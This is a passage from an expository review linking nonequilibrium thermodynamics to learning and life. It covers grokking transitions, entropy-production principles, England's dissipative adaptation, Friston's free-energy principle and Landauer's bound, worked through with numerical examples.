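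Researchers agree less about what kind of transition grokking is, or whether it is one at all. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel model it as an exchange of stability between a memorising state and a rule-learning state. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) considers this the strongest case for calling such jumps genuine phase transitions, and notes that the model shows hysteresis, as the finger movements do. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites other studies that find a continuous transition, and one that compares grokking to the slow settling of glass and finds no phase transition. Similar learning curves can also have different causes. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows in a solvable model that the starting weights, the amount of data and other factors can each delay generalisation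 through a different mechanism.

### Forecasts and hindsight

A measurement that changes before grokking is useful as a forecast only if researchers decide in advance what value counts as a warning and then count the false alarms. Several studies have not yet done this. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes a process close to Haken's, in which the weights first collapse onto a slow, low-dimensional path, then become unstable sideways and escape it. A single direction accounts for 68 to 83 per cent of the variation along the path, but this is less striking given that a random walk in a space of very many dimensions has about 61 per cent of its variation in one direction. The study's measure of the instability separates tasks that grok from those that don't, but only in retrospect.

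Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports that curvature around the path begins to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation and grows 10- to 1,000-fold. Blocking sideways movement prevented grokking, so the movement seems necessary. Artificially raising the curvature did not make grokking happen sooner, so curvature alone does not determine the timing.

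*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) also uses interventions. It treats the overall size of the weights as a control parameter, like the speed of the fingers, and measures how changing it affects the delay. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats the noise in training as a temperature that can move a network out of a poor state. It predicts that the logarithm of the delay is proportional to the number of examples per training step divided by the learning rate. If the delay is 10,000 steps and the formula has no other constants, halving the number of examples per step would cut the delay to 100 steps. This is a risky prediction, but the preprint leaves tests on the usual grokking tasks to later work. Gning and Dohmatob derive the conditions for grokking and the length of the delay in their simplified model, and their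 experiments agree with the calculations.

The most direct attempt at forecasting is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026). It credits Notsawo and colleagues with predicting from early oscillations whether a network will grok, though not when, and notes that Hoogland and colleagues identified stages of training only afterwards. Aoyama and Wilcox predicted when language models form induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. Their formula uses only the training settings and statistics of the text, so it gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* claims to predict how the timing varies between such runs, with error ranges and a blind test registered in advance. If other groups can reproduce this, it will be much stronger evidence than a signal found in old data.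 One of the preprint's indicators, based on the spectrum of the network's internal activity, failed when the researchers tried to confirm it.

That failure is a reason for caution about *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), which proposes a spectral measure as a predictor of grokking. Truong, who co-wrote that paper, makes a broader claim in a separate preprint, *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026). He suggests that language models and the chemistry that preceded life share two order parameters. One is the largest fraction of corrupted data a system can tolerate while still detecting a real change in its surroundings, and the other is the critical strength of feedback from its internal model. Haken would have called these critical values of control parameters, because both are thresholds and neither describes the state of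 a pattern. Truong predicts that the tolerable fraction shrinks with the logarithm of the number of basic representations, which researchers could test, but he leaves the detailed proofs to companion preprints.

It is unclear whether Haken's reduction can work for large language models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes studies which find that the loss, the error that training reduces, curves steeply in a few directions and is almost flat in a great many. Training settles quickly in the steep directions and slowly in the flat ones, whereas a laser near its threshold has many fast variables and very few slow ones. Eliminating the fast variables from a language model would therefore leave nearly all of its variables in place, unless most of the flat directions turn out not to affect what the model does.

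## England and others: driven matter tends towards greater dissipation

Haken's method shows how one pattern takes over near a threshold, but it requires working out the equations for each new system. Other researchers have looked for a rule that would give the direction of change in any driven system. In most of their proposals, that direction is towards greater dissipation.

### The maximum entropy production principle

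In 1975 the climate scientist Garth Paltridge divided the Earth into ten bands of latitude and wrote down the heat balance of each. The heat balances alone could not determine how much heat the winds and oceans carry from the tropics towards the poles. Paltridge chose the flows for which this transport produced the most entropy, instead of simulating the winds. The temperatures, cloud cover and heat flows in his model were close to the observed ones.

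A planet with only two regions shows why such a maximum exists. Suppose the tropics would be at 300 kelvin and the polar regions at 240 if no heat passed between them. Suppose each watt per square metre that does pass cools the tropics by half a kelvin and warms the poles by the same amount. A flow of J watts per square metre then leaves a temperature difference of 60 − J kelvin. The transport produces no entropy when J is 0, because no heat flows, or when J is 60, because the temperatures are equal. Entropy production peaks in between, near J = 30, at about 0.012 watts per kelvin for each square metre.

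The maximum entropy production principle generalises Paltridge's recipe. A driven system should settle into the steady state that produces entropy fastest, among those its constraints allow. The second law does not imply this. Paltridge's success is also less decisive than it looks, because his recipe leaves out the entropy produced when sunlight is turned into infrared radiation. That amounts to roughly 0.9 watts per kelvin for each square metre of the Earth, far more than heat transport produces. The recipe also ignores the Earth's rotation, which affects how the winds carry heat.

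The principle does not contradict Prigogine's theorem of minimum entropy production, because the two compare different sets of states. Prigogine fixed the coefficients that link flows to forces and compared the steady state with nearby transient states. Paltridge compared steady states with one another and let the coefficients vary, since turbulent air can carry more or less heat across the same temperature difference. In the two-region example, the coefficient is the flow divided by the temperature difference, and it equals 1 at the maximum. If the material fixed it at 1, the heat balance would allow only J = 30, so there would be nothing to maximise. *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (2007) derives both a minimum and a maximum from one simple model.

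Roderick Dewar tried to prove the principle in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem* (2003). He used a method from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, which selects the probabilities with the highest Shannon entropy that still agree with what is known. Dewar extended the method from the states of a system, where Jaynes had applied it, to whole histories. In his derivation, histories that produce more entropy are more probable, so he concluded that we should expect to see the steady state with the highest entropy production.

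Critics found several faults in the proof. According to *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, Dewar's first derivation gives Prigogine's minimum near equilibrium, and a main argument in his later work holds only near equilibrium. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) claims the analysis has a fundamental problem at its start. It also reports that Grinstein and Linsker had found that Dewar used two approximations outside their valid range. If these critics are right, support for the principle depends on how well it works in particular cases.

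In 1994 the ecologists Eric Schneider and James Kay extended the idea to life. They argued that a system pushed away from equilibrium breaks down the gradient pushing it in every available way, and that life is one of these ways. An ecosystem should therefore degrade more of the incoming sunlight as it matures. They cited measurements from aircraft in which old forest was much cooler than cleared ground under the same sun. This fits their claim, but plant physiology also explains it, because leaves lose water through the pores they open to take in carbon dioxide, and the evaporation cools them.

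### Irreversibility and heat

England started from a result that physicists already accepted. In 1999 Gavin Crooks considered a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature T, possibly with an outside force doing work on it. If the system follows a particular microscopic path and releases heat Q, then

P(reverse path) / P(path) = exp(−Q/kT).

The reverse path retraces the original from its end, with every velocity reversed and the outside force applied in reverse order. A path that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop releases something like 10²⁰ kT, so nobody ever sees heat from the cloth set the ball rolling again.

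Nobody can follow every atom in a bacterium, but a microbiologist can see whether a flask holds one bacterium or two. Call these conditions I and II. Each covers a vast number of microscopic arrangements, and averaging Crooks's relation over all the paths from I to II gives

P(II → I) / P(I → II) = ⟨exp(−ΔS)⟩.

Here ΔS is the total entropy produced along a path, in units of k. It includes the heat released, divided by kT, and the change in the system's own entropy. The angle brackets mean an average over paths. An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so

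average ΔS ≥ ln [P(I → II) / P(II → I)].

A change that is harder to undo must therefore produce more entropy. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, presented this as a generalisation of the second law. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived his relation between forward and reverse probabilities without assuming random dynamics. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) notes that some researchers consider a generalised law unnecessary, because the ordinary entropy balance for open systems already covers such cases.

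### The minimum heat of a dividing bacterium

Suppose each member of a population copies itself at rate g and falls back into its ingredients at rate δ. The inequality then becomes

ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ).

A replicator that grows fast and rarely falls apart must therefore produce more entropy. England applied this to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years. He calculated that the copying reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and experiments suggest that it releases about 10. DNA is much more durable, so the same reaction would have to release at least 16 to copy DNA at that speed. That is more than it can supply, so DNA could not copy itself this quickly in the same way. England suggested that fragility might have given RNA an advantage early in the history of life.

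For the bacterium *E. coli*, England had to estimate the chance that a new cell turns back into food within one division time of 20 minutes. He reasoned that this must be less likely than every peptide bond, the link that holds proteins together, breaking spontaneously. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, each lasting around 600 years. He counted two such disintegrations because the other cell would keep growing and divide, and one of its daughters would have to fall apart too. This gives a minimum of 42 kT per bond, or 6.7 × 10¹⁰ kT per cell. Building an ordered cell from scattered ingredients adds at most 10 kT per bond.

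A dividing cell releases about 220 kT of heat for each bond, or 1.5 billionths of a joule in total. England concluded that *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum and called this remarkable for an organism that can live in many environments. The minimum is a rough estimate, and in the preprint England (2012) had put it at 75 kT for each bond, using a simpler model of how the cell might disintegrate. England also accepted that *E. coli* might be able to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same heat, and that the speed of its chemical reactions probably limits its growth far more than the second law does.

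Kolchinsky (2024) raises a more basic problem in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*. If a molecule can fall back into its ingredients by itself, the same reaction can also run forwards and build the molecule without a parent. Kolchinsky shows that a molecule that mainly reverts this way must also mainly form this way, so it isn't a replicator. Real replicators usually decay into waste through a different reaction from the one that made them, so the thermodynamics of copying doesn't limit how fast they decay.

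In his examples, England uses rates of decay into waste, assuming that reversion is even slower. Kolchinsky points out that this assumption can be false for RNA. With enough pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, the copying reaction can reverse at about one unit of the chain per minute, whereas England's figure for ordinary decay is four years.

For *E. coli*, the assumption is more plausible, but the bound is weak at real death rates. Around five cells in 10,000 die in each generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6 kT for a whole cell, less than the roughly 20 kT released by splitting one molecule of ATP. A dividing cell produces tens of billions of times more heat than that minimum. This criticism doesn't affect the inequality between forward and reverse probabilities. England's figure of "less than six times" also holds if total disintegration is more likely than a return to food, but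 it compares a measured amount of heat with the probability of an event that nobody has seen.

### Comparing two possible futures

The 2013 bound gives the cost of a change but not which change will happen. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, addressed this by considering a system that starts in condition I and could end in either II or III. They wrote the averaged relation for each outcome and divided one by the other. Their result has four terms:

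ln [P(I → II) / P(I → III)] = ΔN + ΔB + ΔD − ΔV.

Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. N measures how close the arrangements within the final state are to thermal equilibrium, and this term makes the closer outcome more likely. B is the logarithm of the probability of returning to I in the same amount of time. An outcome that is easy to undo is more likely because a low barrier makes travel easier in both directions.

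D is the average dissipated work divided by kT. Dissipated work is the work that the outside force does on the system, minus any part that remains as free energy. V measures how much the dissipated work varies from path to path, so outcomes that dissipate reliably are more likely under the equation. The derivation assumes that the drive is the same forwards and backwards in time, and that it acts for long enough that the system's state no longer depends on the details of its starting arrangement.

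Greater dissipation makes an outcome more likely only when the other terms are equal. If II involves 5 kT more dissipated work than III and nothing else differs, II is about 150 times as likely as III. If II is also 150 times less likely than III to revert, the two are about equally likely. The two terms often offset each other in this way, because dissipation makes a change harder to reverse.

Perunov and colleagues give an example in which the return probabilities are equal. A particle sits in the middle of three states in a row, with a 10 kT energy barrier on each side. An outside force rapidly raises and lowers the left-hand state and its barrier together, so the climb back from the left is always 10 kT. The climb from the middle over the left-hand barrier varies between 5 and 15 kT, and most leftward jumps happen when it is near 5 kT. The left-hand state is then low as well, so the particle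 releases heat when it lands there.

Averaged over a cycle, the particle jumps left about 27 times as often as it jumps right. The equation gives the same ratio. Leftward jumps release 4.5 kT on average, while rightward jumps release nothing. Subtracting the penalty for variation, 1.2, from 4.5 leaves 3.3, which is the logarithm of 27.

Perunov, Marsland and England warn that the idea that driven systems always move towards more dissipation is "too simple to be true in general". One reason is that a system can absorb work and still return to its starting state. In the first version of their paper (2014), they show that D and V are equal and cancel for such paths, so the heat released does not favour one outcome over another.

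### Dissipative adaptation

The argument for a general tendency relies on the enormous number of final states available to a large collection of particles. Perunov and colleagues imagine sorting these states into groups whose members are equally disordered and equally easy to reach. The members of one group could still differ greatly in how much work they absorb while forming. The likeliest of them would then look as if it had been selected for absorbing and dissipating work reliably.

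Resonance is one way this could happen without reproduction or natural selection. A spring absorbs the most work when a force pushes it at its natural frequency. A clump of matter also has natural frequencies, which change with its shape. If the clump happens to take a shape that resonates with the drive, it absorbs more work, which can carry it over a barrier into a new shape. It then loses the energy as heat and is unlikely to go back. This is the mechanism of dissipative adaptation, and England thought it could occur in many kinds of driven matter.

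The argument does not show that the other terms are usually equal, and this is hard to check because calculating the return probabilities requires the rate of every possible transition. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew all these rates could simply simulate the system. For this reason, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post answering the effective accelerationists who cite their paper, doubts that the derivation can predict much, though it considers the derivation sound.

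The equation also concerns the work a system dissipated on the way to its present state, which may differ from what it dissipates once there. England acknowledged this in 2015, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. A wine glass that resonates with a loud note absorbs more and more energy until it shatters, and the shards absorb very little. England concluded that dissipation need not keep rising. Near equilibrium, he wrote, his proposal requires extra entropy production only while a system settles, after which Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production applies.

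### Low rattling

England's group later shifted its focus from how much work a system absorbs to how irregularly the drive shakes it. Pavel Chvykov and England set out this idea for systems with slow and fast variables in *Least Rattling Feedback from Strong Time-scale Separation* (2017). Haken's slaving principle also applies to such systems, but here the drive keeps the fast variables moving, and they exert fluctuating forces on the slow ones. These forces act like heat, with an effective temperature that depends on the arrangement of the slow variables. The system soon leaves arrangements where it is shaken violently and stays longer in those where it is shaken gently. Similarly, sand on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines that hardly move.

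Suppose a particle wanders at random along a line, and the size of each step depends on where the step begins. If steps are typically twice as long on the left half as on the right, the particle spends only a fifth of its time on the left, although no force pushes it to the right. In 2021 Chvykov, England and colleagues proposed a general rule that the probability of an arrangement is roughly proportional to exp(−γR). For a single slow variable, R is the logarithm of the typical size of the random jolts. The constant γ is of order one and depends on the system, and in this example it is 2.

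Low rattling changes the original claim because it does not favour high dissipation as such. An arrangement can be calm because it absorbs little work, or because it absorbs a lot in a regular way, as a swing does when someone pushes it in time. *Least Rattling Feedback from Strong Time-scale Separation* explores this with a simulated cart carrying a rotor that receives repeated kicks. A state can be stable while absorbing a lot of work when the fast variables can move regularly. Whether dissipation rises or falls as a system settles therefore depends on which calm arrangements it can reach.

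The rule is easier to test than the four-term equation because researchers can estimate the jolts by watching each arrangement for a short time, without knowing the probability of a return. It works only if the slow and fast variables are clearly separated and the jolts are irregular enough to resemble random noise. It can also fail in cases like Landauer's heated slope, because it doesn't account for the path between two states.

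## Friston: the free-energy principle

Chvykov and England's rule uses how a drive shakes a system to predict where the system will spend its time. Karl Friston reasons in the opposite direction. He assumes that a system keeps to a limited range of states, as a human body keeps to about 37 °C, and concludes that it will look as if it infers what is happening outside its boundary and acts to keep its observations unsurprising. He uses variational free energy, the upper bound on surprisal from the two-coin example.

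### Smoke and fire

Suppose someone in an office smells smoke. Their generative model has two possible causes, fire and no fire, and it gave fire a probability of 0.1 before they smelled anything. Smoke has a probability of 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.2 if there isn't, since people also burn toast. The probability of fire and smoke together is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability of smoke without fire is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Smoke therefore has a total probability of 0.27 and a surprisal of −ln 0.27, or 1.309 nats. The correct belief in fire is now 0.09/0.27, or 1/3.

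Variational free energy compares the person's actual belief q with the joint probabilities:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)].

By the product rule, p(o, s) equals p(s|o) × p(o). The factor p(o) is the same for every cause, so it comes out of the sum as −ln p(o). What remains is the divergence of the belief from the correct one, which gives the same formula as for the coins:

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)].

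If the person thinks fire and no fire are equally likely, the first formula gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.09) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.18), or 1.368 nats. The second formula gives the same total, made up of 1.309 and a divergence of 0.059. As the belief in fire falls from 0.5 to 1/3, F falls to 1.309, the lowest value any belief can give.

F can also be written as complexity plus inaccuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the belief from the prior, and inaccuracy is the average surprisal of the smoke under each cause, weighted by the belief. Someone who sees smoke and becomes certain that the building is on fire has an inaccuracy of 0.105 nats, because fire explains smoke very well. But that belief is far from the prior, so its complexity is 2.303 nats and F is 2.408. The correct belief explains the smoke less well, with an inaccuracy of 1.108 nats, but its complexity is 0.201, so F is 1.309.

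Changing a belief can't reduce the surprisal itself, but an action can, by changing the observation. If the person opens a window and the smoke clears, the new observation has a probability of 0.73 and a surprisal of 0.315 nats. Friston's theory relies on both perception, which fits beliefs to observations, and action, which changes observations to fit beliefs. The drop in surprisal depends on the model and what the person can smell, so it would be just as large if a fire were still burning behind a closed door.

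### From the cortex to every "thing"

In 2005 Friston used variational free energy in a theory of how the cortex responds to stimuli. In this theory, higher areas of the cortex predict the activity of lower areas, which send back the prediction errors, and the electrical responses that researchers record after a stimulus reflect these errors. In 2010 he proposed free energy as the basis for a unified theory of the brain, covering perception, action and learning. In 2013 he extended the idea to life, using a simulated "primordial soup" in which interacting particles formed a cluster with a boundary.

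*A free energy principle for a particular physics* extended the principle again in 2019, to every "thing" distinguishable from its surroundings. According to *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), any such thing at a nonequilibrium steady state "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". Bayesian inference means updating probabilities based on an observation, as in the smoke example.

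The term "generative model" changed meaning as the theory developed. In 2005 it meant a model the brain had learned and stored in the connections between neurons. In the later theory it means the long-run probability of each combination of states inside a system, at its boundary and outside it. A system doesn't have to learn or store these probabilities, so the theory applies to far more systems but makes a weaker claim about each one.

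*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* also changes the question from what things must do in order to exist, which many biological theories try to answer, to what things must do if they exist. The paper calls the principle so simple that it is almost tautological.

### The steady-state argument

The argument begins with an equation for how the state of the whole world x, the thing and its surroundings together, changes over time:

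dx/dt = f(x) + ω.

Here f is the flow, the average direction and speed of change from each state, and ω is random noise. The argument assumes that the probability p(x) of each state settles to a constant value. A living thing needs a constant supply of energy to stay in such a steady state, and *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) connects this with Prigogine's dissipative structures. But the mathematics applies equally to steady states of high and low entropy, so at this stage it covers a gas that fills its container as well as a cell.

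The next step divides the flow into two parts. In the simplest case,

f = (Γ + Q) ∇ln p.

The gradient ∇ln p points towards more probable states. Γ measures the strength of the noise, and the part of the flow containing Γ climbs the gradient. Q turns the gradient through a right angle, so the part containing Q circulates among equally probable states. If we picture probability as the height of a hill, noise knocks the system down the slope, the Γ part brings it back up, and the Q part carries it around the hill at constant height. This circulation makes the steady state a nonequilibrium one, because it would go the other way in a film of the system played backwards.

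More probable states are probable only because the flow leads there, so climbing towards them need not be purposeful, though it may sound that way. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) accept in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that the starting point is a truism: on average, systems do what they do on average.

The third step introduces a boundary by sorting the variables into external, sensory, active and internal states. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, a term from Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the external states from the internal ones. In a cell, the membrane could be the sensory part and the protein filaments beneath it the active part. For a nervous system, the blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles. In the usual arrangement, external states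 directly influence sensory states but not active or internal ones, and internal states directly influence active states but not sensory or external ones.

The fourth step connects internal states with external states. For each state of the blanket there is an average internal state and an average external state. Suppose that whenever two blanket states have the same average internal state, they also have the same average external state. Each average internal state then corresponds to exactly one average external state. For example, many slightly different images on the retina may produce the same activity in the visual cortex. The condition still holds if the same scene is the average cause of all of them. We can then assign a belief to each of these internal states, meaning a probability distribution over external states centred on the corresponding average external state.

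A thing with too few internal states may not have such a correspondence. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* therefore limits the straightforward use of the principle to things whose internal states and active states each outnumber their sensory states.

The conclusion follows from the definition of F. When the internal state is at its average for a given blanket state, the belief it encodes about the outside is correct, so the divergence is zero and F equals the surprisal. The flow tends towards probable states, which have low surprisal, so the internal and active states look, on average, as if they minimise variational free energy.

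The negative of surprisal is what statisticians call log evidence, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observations. Something that keeps its surprisal low therefore looks as if it is collecting evidence for a model of itself, which the philosopher Jakob Hohwy named self-evidencing. For example, a fish in water keeps having observations typical of a fish, but on land it would soon have very different ones and die.

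The strength of this conclusion depends on what "belief" means. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, a preprint by de Vries (2026), gives complete equations of motion before it mentions beliefs. Assigning beliefs to internal states is an extra step "not forced by the dynamics themselves", and it can be done in more than one way. Ramstead and colleagues argue that anything that estimates a statistical quantity performs inference by mathematical definition, though they suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief". By this standard, the temperature at the centre of a stone is an estimate of the temperature of the air around it.

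The beliefs also have their own entropy, distinct from that of the internal states. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, minimising F increases the entropy of the beliefs and usually reduces that of the internal states.

### A system of three variables

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, work through the argument for systems whose steady state is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. Their smallest example has one external variable η, one blanket variable b and one internal variable μ, with

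−ln p = η² + b² + μ² + ηb + bμ + constant.

No term contains both η and μ, so b is a Markov blanket. If b is 2, the terms containing η are η² + 2η, which are smallest at η = −1, the average of η. The terms containing μ have the same form, so the average of μ is also −1. For any b, both averages are −b/2, so the internal variable matches the external one on average, although the two vary around that average independently.

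Now let the internal state μ stand for the belief that η has a mean of μ and a variance of 1/2, which is its true variance once b is known. The free energy is then

F = 2(μ + b/2)² + b²/2 + constant.

If b is 2 and μ is 0, the belief is centred on 0 when it should be centred on −1, and F is 2 nats above its minimum. With noise of equal strength on all three variables and no circulation, a suitable choice of time units gives

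dμ/dt = −(μ + b/2) + noise.

Apart from the noise, μ moves down the slope of F, at a quarter of its steepness, until it reaches −b/2.

The divergence contributes one of the 2 nats, and the improbability of μ contributes the other. Both are smallest at the same value of μ, so we could predict the same motion from the surprisal alone, without the concept of belief. In this example, calling μ a belief tells us what its value corresponds to outside the blanket, but doesn't change how μ moves.

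The correspondence can fail. Without the term bμ, the average of μ would be 0 whatever the state of the blanket, so μ could not track η. Da Costa and colleagues show, however, that a correspondence almost always exists if the connections are random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables.

They also show that a Markov blanket need not be a physical barrier. With a certain circulation added to the same example, the internal variable obeys

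dμ/dt = 2η + b/2 − μ + noise.

The external variable now affects the internal one directly, but the steady-state probabilities and the blanket are unchanged. Someone who looked only at how often each combination of states occurs could not tell the two systems apart.

Circulation can also make free energy rise for a time. Da Costa and colleagues simulated what happens after a blanket enters an improbable state. Averaged over many runs, free energy fell almost steadily as the system returned to its usual range. But the average can briefly rise if circulation is strong compared with the climbing part of the flow, so "minimise" describes only the overall trend.

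To include action, Da Costa and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory and active states. For a given sensory state, the average active and internal states minimise F. In a Gaussian system, these averages minimise a weighted sum of squared distances from a set point, as some automatic controllers do. Da Costa and colleagues compare this with proportional-integral-derivative control, which corrects an error using its current size, accumulated total and rate of change. They note that more than 90 per cent of engineered controllers use this method or a version without the rate of change.

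An engineer chooses a controller's set point, but in the theory the set point is the average of the system's steady state. A house that is usually at 12 °C because its boiler is broken would therefore count as preferring 12 °C.

### Paths instead of states

A steady state is a strong assumption for anything that grows, ages and dies. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) avoids it by assigning probabilities to whole paths through time. This requires knowing only the flow, which must stay the same over the period in question, and the statistics of the noise.

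The surprisal of a path is called its action. For one variable with a linear flow and noise that has no memory, it is

action = ∫ (dx/dt − f)² / (4Γ) dt + constant.

The expression in brackets is the push that noise must supply to keep the system on the path. The most likely path needs no push, so it has the least action. Suppose f = −x and x starts at 1. On the most likely path, x decays towards 0. To stay at 1 for one unit of time, x needs a constant push of 1, which adds 1/(4Γ) nats to the action. This path is 0.61 times as likely as the most likely one if Γ is 0.5, and 148 times less likely if Γ is 0.05. The system therefore follows the path of least action more closely when the noise is weaker.

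Friston and colleagues use smoother noise than this, and describe a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at a single moment. Their equations are exact if the flow is linear and otherwise accurate only over short periods. Much as before, the internal and external paths are independent given the path of the blanket, and the most likely internal path corresponds to a belief about the external path. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) also covers action, stating that for any path of the sensory states, the most likely path of the active and internal states minimises free energy, or at least makes it stationary.

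This version distinguishes several kinds of "particle", which here means anything with a Markov blanket. An inert particle has no active states, so its internal states can't affect anything outside, and no outside observer could check whether they track the external world. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. They argue that people therefore can't use the principle to claim that all matter has a mind, because claims about minds can concern only particles with active states.

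In a particle with active states, the active path is guaranteed to minimise free energy only if noise on the particle's own states is negligible. If it is negligible, the sensory path determines the particle's actions, so also knowing the external path would not help predict them. Friston and colleagues call such particles conservative. They use "dissipative" for particles that noise does affect, which is not what Prigogine meant by the word.

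They suggest that all large objects might count as conservative, because noise averages out over many molecules. A year earlier, Da Costa and colleagues had considered conservative systems unrepresentative of living ones, but they were describing systems with no noise in the surroundings either, where F would cycle forever between a high and a low value. It is still an open question how closely the noiseless case describes an organism, since its cells are full of random molecular motion.

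The last kind, a strange particle, is a conservative particle whose active states influence its internal states only indirectly, through their sensory effects. Its internal states therefore correspond to beliefs about its own actions as well as about the outside world. Friston and colleagues compare this to a fish that believes the water is carrying it along and delivering food to its mouth, when it is actually swimming.

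They illustrate such behaviour with two earlier simulations. In one, a simulated arm was built to expect that a series of points would attract its finger. Forces at the joints cancelled the difference between the expected and the sensed movement, and the finger traced shapes like handwriting. In the other, a simulated eye looked at an upright face, and the model selected the eye movements that would best distinguish it from an upside-down or rotated one. It selected them by expected free energy, a score that in general combines information gain with preferred outcomes. The researchers wrote both generative models, so the simulations show that the equations can produce purposeful-looking behaviour, but not that animals produce it this way.

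### Principle and process theories

Friston and his co-authors often compare the free-energy principle with the principle of least action in mechanics. According to that principle, a thrown ball follows a path for which a quantity calculated from its kinetic and potential energy doesn't change when the path is altered very slightly. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* points out that the principle of least action allows a physicist to calculate the path of a particular ball but doesn't tell anyone how to throw one. The paper likewise holds that the free-energy principle is not falsifiable as a mathematical statement. But a researcher who commits to a specific generative model has a falsifiable theory.

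The comparison is logically fair, but mechanics has a practical advantage. Physicists can use the same formula for the energy of every ball, and they have measured the strength of gravity separately. Nobody has a similar formula for the generative model of a bacterium or a person, so researchers have to propose a model in each case, and most of their predictions come from it. The free-energy principle also applies only where its assumptions hold. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) sets these out as three separate conditions, and critics doubt that many real systems meet all three.

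"Free energy: a user's guide", published in *Biology and Philosophy*, distinguishes the mathematical, empirical and general claims that supporters of active inference make. The steady-state and path arguments are mathematical. A process theory is empirical because it proposes how a particular system carries out inference. Gottwald and Braun similarly distinguished "as if" models from process models.

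Predictive coding is the best-known process theory associated with the principle. Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 °C, with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with a variance of 1 reads 23 °C. If v is their estimate, then

F = (v − 20)²/8 + (23 − v)²/2 + constant.

The estimate can reach the minimum of F by following

dv/dt = (23 − v) − (v − 20)/4.

Each term is an error divided by its variance, so the more reliable source has more influence. The estimate settles at 22.4 °C. According to predictive coding, the brain does this in many layers, with some neurons carrying estimates and others carrying errors. This is a claim about anatomy and electrical activity, so researchers can look for such neurons. Predictive coding also doesn't depend on the free-energy principle, since Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a predictive coding model of the visual cortex in 1999.

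Active inference applies the same approach to behaviour. In its simplest form, the brain predicts that the arm is somewhere it isn't yet, and reflexes remove the error by moving the arm. More elaborate versions use a generative model of the future to choose between plans. De Vries notes that in an artificial agent, the designer chooses how internal states represent beliefs. An engineer can therefore build such an agent without deciding whether every "thing" performs inference.

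If neuroscientists found no neurons that carry prediction errors, that would cast serious doubt on predictive coding but not on the free-energy principle, because the brain could encode its beliefs in some other way. For the same reason, finding those neurons would support Friston's 2005 theory of the cortex but would not show that his 2019 claim about every "thing" is true.

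## The view that thermodynamics sets costs but no direction

Friston measures inference in nats and doesn't specify how many joules it takes. In a separate line of research, which began with computers, researchers calculate the minimum energy needed to erase information, predict and learn. Their results support the view that thermodynamics limits how little energy a system needs to learn, but doesn't determine what it will learn, want or become.

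### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, who later criticised Prigogine's theorem, worked out the cost of resetting a computer's memory. Suppose a single gas particle in a cylinder stores one bit, which is 1 if the particle is in the top half and 0 if it is in the bottom half. Someone can erase the bit by pushing a piston down until the particle must be in the bottom half, wherever it started. If both halves were equally likely, the particle's entropy falls by k ln 2, and at least that much entropy has to leave as heat. At 300 kelvin, the minimum heat is

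kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The minimum is lower if the bit is partly predictable. A bit that is 1 nine times in ten, like the bent coin, has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so erasing it can take as little as 0.33 kT of energy instead of 0.69 kT.

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid releasing this heat by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. But it usually has to keep its inputs too, and overwriting them to start a new problem releases heat. Landauer's heat is also not necessarily wasted. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) note in the preprint *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* that if the piston moves slowly enough, letting it back up slowly returns all the work, so only the heat released beyond Landauer's minimum cannot be recovered.

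### The gap between AI chips and the bound

Nvidia's specifications for the H100, a chip that many companies have used to train language models, give a maximum power of 700 watts and a peak rate of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The energy per operation is therefore

700 / (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

At Landauer's minimum, this energy could erase about 250 million bits. An operation here is one multiplication or addition, which erases more than one bit, but even if it erased 1,000, the chip would be using 250,000 times the minimum. Newer chips use less energy per operation, partly because they work with shorter numbers, but a tenfold improvement would still leave them at 25,000 times the minimum.

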